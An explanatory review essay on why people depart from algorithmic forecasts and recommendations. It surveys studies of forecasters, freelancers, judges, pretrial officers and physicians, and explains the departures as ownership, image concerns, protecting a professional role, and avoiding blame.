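*Experts' Stated Behavior* (Boulaksil and Franses, 2008) surveyed sales forecasters at a single company and compared their answers with their actual forecasts. According to the journal version, 100 forecasters received the questionnaire and 42, in 20 countries, completed it. The respondents said the company's model was inadequate and missed relevant events, and that they needed to adjust more when sales had fluctuated greatly. They also said they wanted to know more about how the model worked.

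Boulaksil and Franses found other possible causes in the forecasts, where forecasters tended to count the same information twice and to react strongly to recent swings in sales. For example, a forecaster might raise a figure because sales had been growing, even though the model's forecast already included that growth. The more confident forecasters felt, the further they departed from the model. None of this is direct evidence that they wanted to make the forecasts their own, since overconfident people who cared only about accuracy could behave the same way.

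The 22 respondents mentioned earlier, who said they did not use the model's forecast, had the most control over their own. Franses and Legerstee report that these forecasters tended to differ more from the model, to do so month after month, and to predict higher sales. They also believed the model persistently missed important variables. The other 20 preferred small changes and believed the model had the trend right but missed recent events in their own country. In a large set of pharmaceutical sales forecasts, Franses and Legerstee found that forecasts closer to the model's tended to have smaller errors. Forecasters who start from scratch may therefore lose accuracy. But erratic sales could explain both the large departures and the large errors, because they are harder for everyone to forecast.

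Any manager would accept "the model missed an event" as a reason for changing a forecast, but not "I wanted the number to be mine," so survey answers may understate ownership as a motive. The wording of a question can also make a motive easier to admit. Gönül's respondents may have been willing to endorse control partly because the questionnaire paired it with responsibility, which sounds admirable.

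### Weather forecasters as authors

Ethnographers watch people work for long periods, so they rely less on what people say about themselves. Two sociologists have studied forecasters at the US National Weather Service, who use the output of computer models to prepare forecasts for their own areas. For *Authors of the Storm* (2007), Gary Alan Fine observed and interviewed forecasters at several offices in the Midwest and at the Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma. Fine treats forecasts as something forecasters write, and argues that both the weather and the culture of the local office shape them.

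Phaedra Daipha spent years at one of the service's offices in the Northeast for *Masters of Uncertainty* (2015). In Daipha's account, the forecasters regarded even powerful models as a substitute for the real weather outside. To produce a forecast that made sense locally, they combined the models with any other information they could find, a process Daipha compares to making a collage.

The weather forecasters and the logistics managers both reworked a computer's output until they were satisfied with it. But weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, often within a day, and Daipha considers this rapid feedback a major reason for their skill at judging uncertainty. The logistics managers could not compare results because they had discarded the forecasts they needed. Changing a forecast to make it one's own may therefore do less harm when people can see the results of their changes.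 The ethnographies cannot show how much of the weather forecasters' editing was unnecessary. That question became more pressing as models improved and the weather service began to limit editing.

### Whether ownership is worth some accuracy

A company might reasonably accept a less accurate forecast if people were more committed to it. If the factory, the sales team and the finance department distrust the official forecast, each may plan with its own figures. An adjustment that wins their support could be good for the company, even though it would still be performative.

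An example with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose the algorithm's forecast has an average error of 100 units. After editing, the error is 110 units, which is about the same proportional loss as upward adjustments caused at the pharmaceutical company. Everyone follows the edited forecast. If the company leaves the forecast unedited, the departments follow it with probability p, and otherwise use their own figures, which have an average error of 130 units. The expected error without editing is then

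100p + 130(1 − p) = 130 − 30p

This is more than 110 when p is below two-thirds, so editing is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that people would ignore the unedited forecast. If they would almost certainly have followed it, editing only adds error. When editing barely affects accuracy, as with the refitted baselines, even a small gain in commitment would offset the added error, though not necessarily the time spent editing.

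Experiments confirm that people accept a forecast more readily if they helped to produce it. Önkal and colleagues describe one by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, in which some participants chose the forecasting method and its parameters while others left these choices to the software. The first group then changed 16% of the forecasts and the second group changed 37%. Experiments in which people could slightly modify an algorithm's output suggest the same. But the participants who chose the method had already influenced the forecast, so they may have made their changes earlier rather than made fewer. The logistics managers did much the same when they chose how much sales history to use to get the line they wanted.

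People can also find a forecast more acceptable when someone else has reviewed and adjusted it. Önkal and colleagues gave 86 business students the same forecasts of 18 artificial share prices. They told one group that the forecasts came straight from advanced software, and the other that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them. The second group made smaller or fewer changes to the interval forecasts, which gave a price range instead of a single figure. If the students had only wanted to make the forecasts their own, a stranger's adjustments should not have reduced their changes. Some people who seem to want ownership of a forecast may therefore want a competent person, not necessarily themselves, to have checked the computer's work.

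A good explanation may serve the same purpose. In one of Gönül's experiments, participants received forecasts that an expert had already adjusted, along with the reasons for the adjustments. They changed 40% of the single-figure forecasts when they found the explanation helpful, and about 70% when they found it misleading or of no real value. People who already agreed with a forecast may have been more likely to call its explanation helpful, so this difference doesn't prove that explanations reduce changes.

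People also change forecasts when they have no plan to support. Önkal and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, who gave graduate students good statistical forecasts and paid them according to the accuracy of their final figures. The screen continuously showed the students what they had earned and what they would have earned by leaving the forecasts alone. They still kept changing a large share of the forecasts, and earned less as a result. In a second experiment, the researchers made the forecasts artificially accurate by averaging them with the actual outcomes. The students made fewer changes, but those changes still made the forecasts worse. Either overconfidence or a liking for one's own figures can explain this behaviour, but commitment among colleagues cannot.

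At the pharmaceutical company, the central team seems to have won support for the new system without letting people refit the baselines. Its members showed local staff the value of the new baseline and worked with them on the final forecast. A senior manager said that this built trust and made local teams feel that they were "not just receiving a number from the top". But local teams could still adjust the result, so the company never asked them to accept a forecast they could not change. Fildes and Goodwin also had no measure of commitment under either system. To test whether the benefits of ownership outweigh its drawbacks, a company would need to compare how closely its departments followed edited and unedited forecasts when they placed orders and set production.

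## Departing from the algorithm to look competent and needed

A planner who changes a forecast to look competent needs other people to notice the change, unlike one who only wants to own the forecast. A manager who sees an employee accept every figure the software produces may wonder what the employee contributes. The employee can avoid that question by changing a figure now and then, with or without a good reason.

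### What an observer infers from a departure

An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose half of a company's workers are skilled. Skilled workers notice things the algorithm misses and have good reason to depart from it in 40% of cases, while less skilled workers have good reason in only 10%. At first, everyone departs only with good reason. The manager can see whether a worker departed, but not why, and never learns whether the worker or the algorithm was right.

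Suppose 50 skilled and 50 less skilled workers each handle one case, and 20 of the skilled workers and 5 of the others depart from the algorithm. A manager who sees a worker depart should put the chance that the worker is skilled at 20 in 25, or 80%. Of the 75 workers who agree with the algorithm, 30 are skilled, so the chance for a worker who agrees is 40%. A less skilled worker with no reason to depart can therefore raise the manager's estimate from 40% to 80% by departing anyway.

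The signal weakens as more people exploit it. Suppose the skilled workers still depart in 40% of cases, but the less skilled now depart in a share q. The manager's estimates should then be

after a departure: 0.4/(0.4 + q)

after an agreement: 0.6/(1.6 − q)

When less skilled workers depart from the algorithm in 30% of cases (q = 30%), the manager sees a 57% chance that a worker who departs is skilled, and a 46% chance for one who doesn't. Departing then gains a worker 11 points, compared with 40 when less skilled workers depart only with good reason. When q reaches 40%, both chances are 50%, and the manager learns nothing from a departure. Less skilled workers will stop increasing their departures before that point if departing without good reason bothers them or takes effort. If avoiding this matters as much to them as 11 points of reputation, they will stop at 30%, and two-thirds of their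 departures will have no good reason.

Letting the manager see how departures turn out reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose well-founded departures prove right 80% of the time and groundless ones 20%. A wrong departure now damages the worker's reputation. If groundless departures have no other cost, the less skilled will stop when they depart in about 25% of cases instead of 40%. At that point, a groundless departure and an agreement both leave the manager's estimate at about 44% on average. (This ignores anything the manager might learn from how agreements turn out.)

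Economists study this behaviour in models of career concerns, in which people make decisions partly to influence what others think of their ability. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) model managers who want to seem quick to learn. New managers overreact to their own information, because the most able managers have the best information and so change course the most. Later they become too reluctant to change, because changing would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. In *Careerist Judges and the Appeals Process*, Levy (2005) finds that judges who want to show that they can interpret the law well contradict earlier decisions too often. Neither model includes an algorithm, but following an algorithm's recommendation, like following a precedent, reveals little about a person's own ability.

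### Making reliance on AI visible

Almog's experiment with freelancers, described earlier, tested whether people depart from AI more when someone is watching. In July 2025, Almog advertised a 30-minute job on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, under the company name BuildingAI. The job paid $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", the kind of labelling companies pay for to train AI systems. After choosing a category, each worker saw the AI's answer and could switch to it or keep their own. The workers' first answers were right about 55% of the time, far less often than the AI's.

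Workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30% would get a second job at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned them to three conditions. The specialist saw only accuracy in the private condition, and also saw switching in the public one. The third condition was the same as the public one, except that workers also read that Almog had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record on Upwork. All three groups read that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task, again with AI help, so the stated criterion gave them no reason to avoid the AI.

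The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them. They switched 4.3 percentage points less often than the private group, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They therefore lost roughly six correct answers for every ten extra recommendations they refused. In the private group, 24.7% of workers did better than the AI would have alone, compared with 18.5% in the public groups.

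The workers did not make up for using the AI less by trying harder. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The public groups' extra refusals were about as useful as random ones. When Almog simulated the private group refusing a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted, their average gain from having the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the public groups' 20.3.

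After the task, Almog offered to post feedback on each worker's public profile and let them choose its final sentence, which could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence. In the public groups, where workers read that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, 25.8% did. Effort was the most popular choice in both cases. In a later questionnaire, workers rated confidence as the least important trait to show employers in general but the most important for work with AI.

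This may explain why workers gave up accuracy that the specialist could see. A person can show confidence by rejecting the AI's answer even if their own is wrong. However, the public groups had also read that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that their chosen sentence could help. Reading this may have given them a concern they didn't already have. They read it after the image task, so it can't explain why they had used the AI less.

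Almog expected the assurance about candidates' records to reduce the effect, since a specialist who already knows that a worker is good should infer less from the worker's use of AI. The assurance made no difference. Workers often said that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Workers with a longer history on Upwork also reacted as strongly as newer ones. This is only a weak test of Prendergast and Stole's idea that newcomers have more to prove, because the specialist saw anonymous profiles and couldn't tell who was experienced.

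Almog then asked 93 rehired workers from the public groups to play the specialist. Each scored 20 real profiles that showed a worker's accuracy and how often that worker had switched to the AI's answer. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with workers they scored higher, and they earned money for each correct answer their paired worker gave in the second job. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching. Switching to the AI's answer three more times therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The link between AI use and score was statistically significant for 70 evaluators, 69 of whom marked AI use down.

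The evaluators may have had a sensible reason for this. Fifty images are a small sample, and a worker whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score between 70% and 90% by luck. If two workers have the same score, the one who switched less probably had better first answers and may be more skilled. But all the evaluators had read the earlier message about employers' concerns, which may have made them harsher.

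### When there is nothing to gain

The Upwork workers wanted another job, so they had a financial reason to care about their image. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* tested whether people would still avoid AI without that financial reason. Almog recruited 220 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, to do the same image task. They earned $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was right. Afterward, each person joined a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that Almog would also compare their use of AI with the average during the call.

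Expecting this comparison reduced AI use from 44% of images to 39.5% and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. People who expected it were also more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call (42 of 110, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group). They lowered their own chances of winning the bonus, apparently to avoid a moment of embarrassment, even though they would probably never meet Almog again and Almog's opinion couldn't affect their pay.

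The effect came mainly from non-white participants. Their AI use fell by 9.6 percentage points more than that of white participants, who showed no response. Almog presents this as exploratory, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups, so it may be due to chance.

In both experiments, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's, so accepting its recommendation meant visibly giving up their own answer. That may be more embarrassing than following advice they saw from the start. But few people would consider recognizing a blurred oven a test of professional skill, and a doctor or judge might care much more about seeming to need a computer's help.

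### How colleagues judge people who use AI

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found across four experiments with 4,439 participants that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the idea for the research came from employees who hesitated to use generative AI because of how it would look, not because of problems with its output.

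Reif and colleagues' poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that observers rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than those who got help from other sources. Those sources included colleagues and other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business in *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, so the penalty is not simply for needing help. Observers seem to regard asking an AI as avoiding work in a way that asking a colleague is not.

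Identical work can also earn a lower rating when people think AI helped to produce it. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess the same code with different descriptions of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Almog cites a similar finding by Yang and colleagues in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025). Physicians who judged colleagues in short fictional scenarios saw those who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills.

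These studies confirm that the penalty exists, but not that it makes people change an algorithm's output. An engineer who fears looking lazy can accept the AI's code unchanged without telling anyone, and the Fuqua School of Business mentions hiding AI use as one result of the penalty. A bail judge can't hide that she followed a recommendation if the court records it beside her decision. Almog notes that AI recommendations leave a lasting record, unlike a colleague's remark in a meeting. The same worry therefore probably leads people to hide their AI use where it is private, and to depart from the algorithm needlessly where it is recorded. Keeping the record from evaluators might remove the reason for these departures, but it would also make it harder to notice when people accept recommendations without checking them.

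### Protecting a role

Even an employee with an excellent reputation may worry that the employer will decide it needs only the algorithm. In the earlier example, workers compete to look more skilled than one another, but when a whole profession feels threatened, its members share an interest in showing that the algorithm needs human correction. A planner who departs from the software also makes the other planners look useful. The tiny "calling card" adjustments that Fildes and Goodwin described could serve to show either one planner's skill or the need for planners in general.

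Ethnographers have looked for this motive in workplaces where managers imposed algorithms on professionals. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by Angèle Christin, compares newsrooms, where software tracked how many people read each article, with criminal courts, where software estimated how likely defendants were to reoffend or miss court. Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. In both settings, what the algorithms did differed from what managers intended, a gap Christin calls decoupling. Journalists and legal professionals limited the algorithms' influence by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or openly criticizing them.

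In the Stanford News article *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), people's stated reasons for avoiding or distrusting algorithms had little to do with keeping their jobs. A writer said he or she avoided the traffic figures because they were stressful, and a former prosecutor thought the data behind risk scores were "controversial". Court staff also doubted tools built by for-profit companies. People protecting their positions might well give these reasons, but so might people with no such motive.

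In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2020), Brayne and Christin put more weight on threats to people's roles. Their study draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. As Pruss (2023) explains in *Ghosting the Machine*, police officers and legal professionals believed that managers could use the new tools to monitor their performance and narrow their discretion. These workers also feared deskilling, in which a job comes to need less expertise and the people doing it become easier to replace or control. They responded by stalling or by corrupting the system's data to make it useless. Resistance was strongest where managers used a tool both to predict crime and to check on staff.

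Surveillance and deskilling are different threats and may lead to different behaviour. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) mentions earlier research in which police officers interfered with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers couldn't hear their conversations. This protected the officers' privacy but didn't make their judgment look better than an algorithm's. Corrupting data, by contrast, changes an algorithm's output by changing its inputs. Officers might do it to make the algorithm look unreliable, or only to stop managers from tracking them.

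### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Pruss's study of Pennsylvania shows how easy it is to think professionals are acting because they feel threatened when there are other causes. In July 2020 the state's sentencing commission introduced a tool to help judges identify people who might be suitable for alternatives to prison. It used factors such as age, sex and previous convictions to score a defendant's risk of reconviction from 0 to 18. After years of public criticism, the commission decided not to show judges the scores. If a defendant's risk was low or high, the sentencing form displayed only the words "Additional Information", which advised the judge to seek more, usually by ordering a background report.

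Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Some judges talked as if they had a role to defend. One declared within ten seconds that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Another said that if a computer program made all the decisions, "you don't need me out there". Seven described their own sentencing as better than other judges'. Taken alone, these remarks could be read as fear of deskilling.

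Pruss argues that this fear doesn't explain why the judges ignored the tool. Most supported using data in sentencing, wanted more of it and followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than the tool does. Nor does distrust of algorithms explain it, because even judges who enthusiastically supported other risk tools ignored this one. Judges most often ignored it because they found it useless. It advised them on when to order a background report, but they already had settled habits for that, and many learned little from the reports. They also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe their county used it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

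This is a convincing account of why this tool failed. It is less informative about how judges would treat a tool that threatened them, because a label they could overlook posed little threat. Judges may also have found it easier to call the tool useless than to admit they felt threatened. But their ignorance of the tool is hard to explain as self-protection, and Pruss's sample probably knew more about it than most judges, since only 17% of those Pruss approached took part and some declined because they knew too little about it.

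Some of the resistance also rested on sound objections. A background report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail longer than necessary. Outside auditors had recommended dropping the tool's high-risk category because it was inaccurate, but the commission kept the category and raised its cut-off. Ignoring the tool for these reasons was not a performative intervention, because the judge was trying to make a better decision.

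### Ignoring advice and altering it

The Pennsylvania judges also didn't alter the recommendations. A judge who never reads a recommendation decides as if it didn't exist, and sometimes agrees with it by accident. But a person who departs from an algorithm to look skilled has to know what it recommended. Clearer forms and better training might help judges who can't find the recommendation, but would do little for people who read it and want to be seen disagreeing.

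Riley found much clearer cases of alteration among pretrial officers, who calculate a defendant's risk score and pass the resulting recommendation to the judge. Riley interviewed 74 people, most of them pretrial staff, and visited eight jurisdictions in Virginia. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would change the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new result. Officers could also formally override recommendations, but state guidelines limited them to overriding 15%. Some got around the limit by sending the judge written comments instead.

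The wish to look competent doesn't explain these changes well, because pretrial officers do this work out of public view and an altered entry for drug history can't impress people who don't know about it. Some officers recommended detention for people with severe addictions because they feared an overdose, which the tool wasn't designed to predict. Others worried about being blamed. Officers also disagreed about what good professional judgment required. One refused to override the tool at all, believing that it gave the best results when staff left it alone.

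The evidence for these two motives is uneven. Almog's experiments show that being watched makes people depart from good advice, which measurably reduces their accuracy, but only in a simple task. The ethnographies cover real professions where much more is at stake, but they mostly describe people avoiding algorithms, and none separates the wish to seem needed from the effects of surveillance, doubt or indifference.

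### Where using AI looks good

The wish to look competent, which causes needless overrides in some offices, can cause rubber-stamping in others. Suppose a company's managers believe that good employees know how to use its software and that only weak ones resist it. If half the workers are skilled, and skilled workers depart from the algorithm in 10% of cases and less skilled workers in 30%, a manager should put the chance that a worker is skilled at 25% after a departure and 56% after an agreement. A worker who has spotted a real error may then keep quiet about it.

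Almog's model also applies when evaluators reward reliance on AI. If the reward is worth five percentage points of accuracy, a worker will switch to an AI that is right 85% of the time whenever they are less than 90% sure of their own answer. A worker who is 88% sure will give up an answer that was more likely to be right than the AI's. Accuracy therefore falls whether evaluators penalize or reward reliance. Almog's experiments tested only settings where workers expected a penalty, so the effect of a reward is still theoretical.

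The penalty for using AI seems to depend on who is judging. In a hiring experiment reported in a poster by Reif and colleagues, people who didn't use AI were less likely to hire AI users. If disapproval comes mainly from non-users, it should weaken as more managers use AI.

An employer may also be able to reduce the stigma of using an algorithm. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites Grimon and Mills's (2025) study of child protection workers who used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Managers encouraged the workers to consult it in team meetings, and training taught them that it used only a family's background, while they knew what the caller had reported. Workers made better decisions when they had the algorithm. Almog suggests that the managers' encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using it. But the training could also have improved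 decisions without affecting stigma, by teaching workers when they had information the algorithm lacked.

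## Altering outputs to avoid blame

People deciding whether to follow an algorithm may also consider who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly. Following it can shift some of the blame to the software or to whoever introduced it, while overriding it can let critics say that the person ignored a warning. Fear of blame can lead people to approve outputs without scrutiny, but it can also lead them to override outputs needlessly.

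### How a recommendation changes the blame

Suppose an officer must decide whether to detain a defendant who has a 2% chance of committing a serious crime if released. Detention places a burden of 1 unit on the officer, from the paperwork and the discomfort of jailing someone no court has convicted. If the officer releases the defendant on their own judgment and the crime happens, they suffer 100 units of blame. The expected blame from release is 2% of 100, or 2 units, so the officer detains the defendant. If a risk-assessment tool had recommended release, the officer would suffer only 40 units of blame for the same crime. The expected blame would fall to 0.8 units, so the officer would release the defendant, even though the chance of a serious crime would still be 2%.

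With these numbers, the officer releases anyone whose risk is below 1% when deciding alone, and anyone below 2.5% when the tool recommends release. The tool can also make the officer stricter. If releasing someone against its advice would bring 200 units of blame, the limit drops to 0.5%. The officer would then detain a defendant with a 0.7% risk whom they would have released without the tool.

For a notorious charge, such as child sexual abuse, the tool may not protect the officer from blame. If people would be just as angry with the officer whatever the tool recommended, expected blame stays at 2, and the officer overrides a recommendation to release. The officer may do this while fully accepting the tool's risk estimate.

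### Pretrial officers who feared a backlash

Riley found officers who described overrides meant to avoid blame. Riley first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states by video call, then 48 people in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same tool. The Virginia group included 16 public defenders and a judge. Riley also shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and visited two jails.

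Virginia's tool converts facts about a defendant into a risk level, then combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer puts the recommendation in a report for the judge and can override it with a short written justification.

Although people charged with child sex offences often had no criminal record, one officer did not recommend releasing them, "based just on the optics of the charge". Another opposed release in rape cases so that nobody could trace a later crime to the pretrial agency's advice. This officer wanted any decision to release to be the judge's: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The remark is unusually direct evidence of a wish to avoid blame, because an officer who mainly feared another rape would have been just as worried if the judge released the defendant.

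To avoid blame, one agency added a disclaimer to every report but left the recommendations unchanged. The disclaimer said that the recommendation was generated by software and did not reflect the personal or professional opinion of anyone at the agency. The agency added it after many "uncomfortable" exchanges in which officers felt that prosecutors blamed them personally for the tool's recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or child sex offences. The disclaimer still alters the output because it may lead judges to give the recommendations less weight, including those the officers agree with.

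Officers can also change the inputs, as one did in borderline cases. Vague definitions make this easier. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while another at the same agency required 30. The state's manual treats past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but doesn't say how far back to look. In the earlier example, an officer who wanted to release a defendant could reduce the officer's own expected blame from at least 2 to 0.8 by adjusting an entry until the tool recommended release, as long as nobody noticed. The officer who changed inputs in borderline cases described this as fine-tuning the decision and did not give avoiding blame as a reason.

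Officers in Virginia can use written comments to get around the state's 15% limit on formal overrides, and the state seems to enforce the limit loosely. It questioned one officer who overrode the tool often, but never imposed a penalty. In places with no formal override policy, staff found other ways to influence judges. One person described a head of pretrial services who took cake to judges' meetings and had supervisors write narratives for the judges to receive with the other case documents.

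Kentucky leaves less room to change the inputs. State-run call centres there calculate the scores with a tool that doesn't require interviewing the defendant. But the state's Supreme Court has officers write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and criminal records, which the officers can use to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Riley suggests that standardizing the scores may only move the variation to a later stage.

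Riley describes overrides, a term that in this study includes changed inputs and written comments, along four dimensions:

- Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour.
- Traceability is whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer.
- Observability is who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule.

When an officer formally overrides an output, the written reasons go on record, so the court can read them and the state can count the overrides. An officer who instead tries out different entries for employment does so alone, and the loose definitions make it hard to show that the officer broke a rule.

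Officers who are worried about blame benefit from a visible, traceable override when they want a defendant to stay in jail, because their objection will be on record if the judge releases the defendant anyway. When they want a defendant released, they have more reason to change the inputs, so that the recommendation seems to come from the tool.

Riley's interviews show that some officers override recommendations to avoid blame, but not how many do so or how often. Most of the jurisdictions in the first stage had won grants for reducing their jail populations, so they may not be typical.

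### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a new law gave them a recommendation, even though the prediction behind it stayed the same. From March 2011, pretrial officers scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested from 0 to 24. They could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a law introduced a recommendation of "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

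Albright used this change to test two explanations of how recommendations work. If they only inform judges about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk levels. If they also reduce the blame for a bad outcome, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The share for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly.

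This comparison is flawed because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the prediction for the first time. Albright therefore looked at defendants on either side of the two cut-offs.

At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, a one-point difference in the score changes the label and, after the law, also the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below this cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the recommendation could have added at most 6.2 percentage points.

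At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, only the label changes, because both groups got the same recommendation. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges who heard the labels reacted to them the same way in both periods, judges must have used the labels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9). The new use of labels in the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Defendants just above the high-risk cut-off got lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is the 30–40% increase mentioned earlier.

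Albright also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, but the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Fear of blame would explain why judges had been so strict. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court. Once the law was in place, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could point to the legislature's recommendation. Albright also gives an example of the opposite effect. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a person who then committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

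Albright's results show that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but they don't measure blame directly. Judges may have followed the new recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because following it was easier than giving a reason for an override. The study also groups cases by risk score, not by how notorious the charge was, so it doesn't contradict Riley's officers, who found that the tool didn't protect them from blame in the cases they feared most.

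The Kentucky recommendation seems to have made a cautious group of judges more lenient, as the legislature intended. McLaughlin and Spiess instead model a judge who already weighs the harms correctly, so a personal penalty for departing from a recommendation can only make that judge's decisions worse.

In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. As before, wrongly jailing someone does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing someone does 4. The average harm per case is 0.40 if the judge gets no recommendation, and 0.20 if the judge gets one and cares only about these harms. If the judge also faces a personal penalty of 5 for wrongly releasing someone against advice,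 the average harm rises to about 0.21. Even with a judge who is too afraid ever to release someone against advice, it would be 0.225.

In this example, fear of blame removes only a small part of the algorithm's benefit. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation does more harm than giving none. This can happen when the algorithm adds little to what the judge knows, but the judge risks serious blame for departing from it. They suggest that an algorithm should recommend the cautious option less often if people are afraid to reject that recommendation, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

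### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Doctors who depart from an AI's advice may have to defend themselves in court. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that some doctors interviewed feared legal trouble if their own assessment did not match the AI's. Another said that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

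Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed about 2,000 US adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

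Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with higher figures meaning that the decision seemed more reasonable. (The article prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, but its other statistics imply 6.07.)

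| Treatment given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

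In 2020, US adults rated each dose, standard or nonstandard, 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the difference was only 0.42 points for each dose. Attitudes may have changed as people became more familiar with AI, but the two studies also worded their questions differently.

All four groups rated a physician who rejected standard advice lowest. A physician who has good reason to think a patient needs unusual treatment therefore takes a legal risk by overriding an AI that recommends standard treatment. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the 2023 participants rated accepting and rejecting it about the same, so fear of a lawsuit would give the physician little reason to prefer either.

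Neither study included a physician who worked without AI, so their results can't separate the protection from following advice from the danger of rejecting it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included a version without AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist failed to notice bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

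Disagreeing with the AI raised the radiologist's risk of blame about three times as much as agreeing with it lowered that risk. With roughly 260 people reading each of the five versions of the case, the reduction could be due to chance. A radiologist who thinks an AI has raised a false alarm has good reason to report a possible bleed anyway. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that patients then face unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety.

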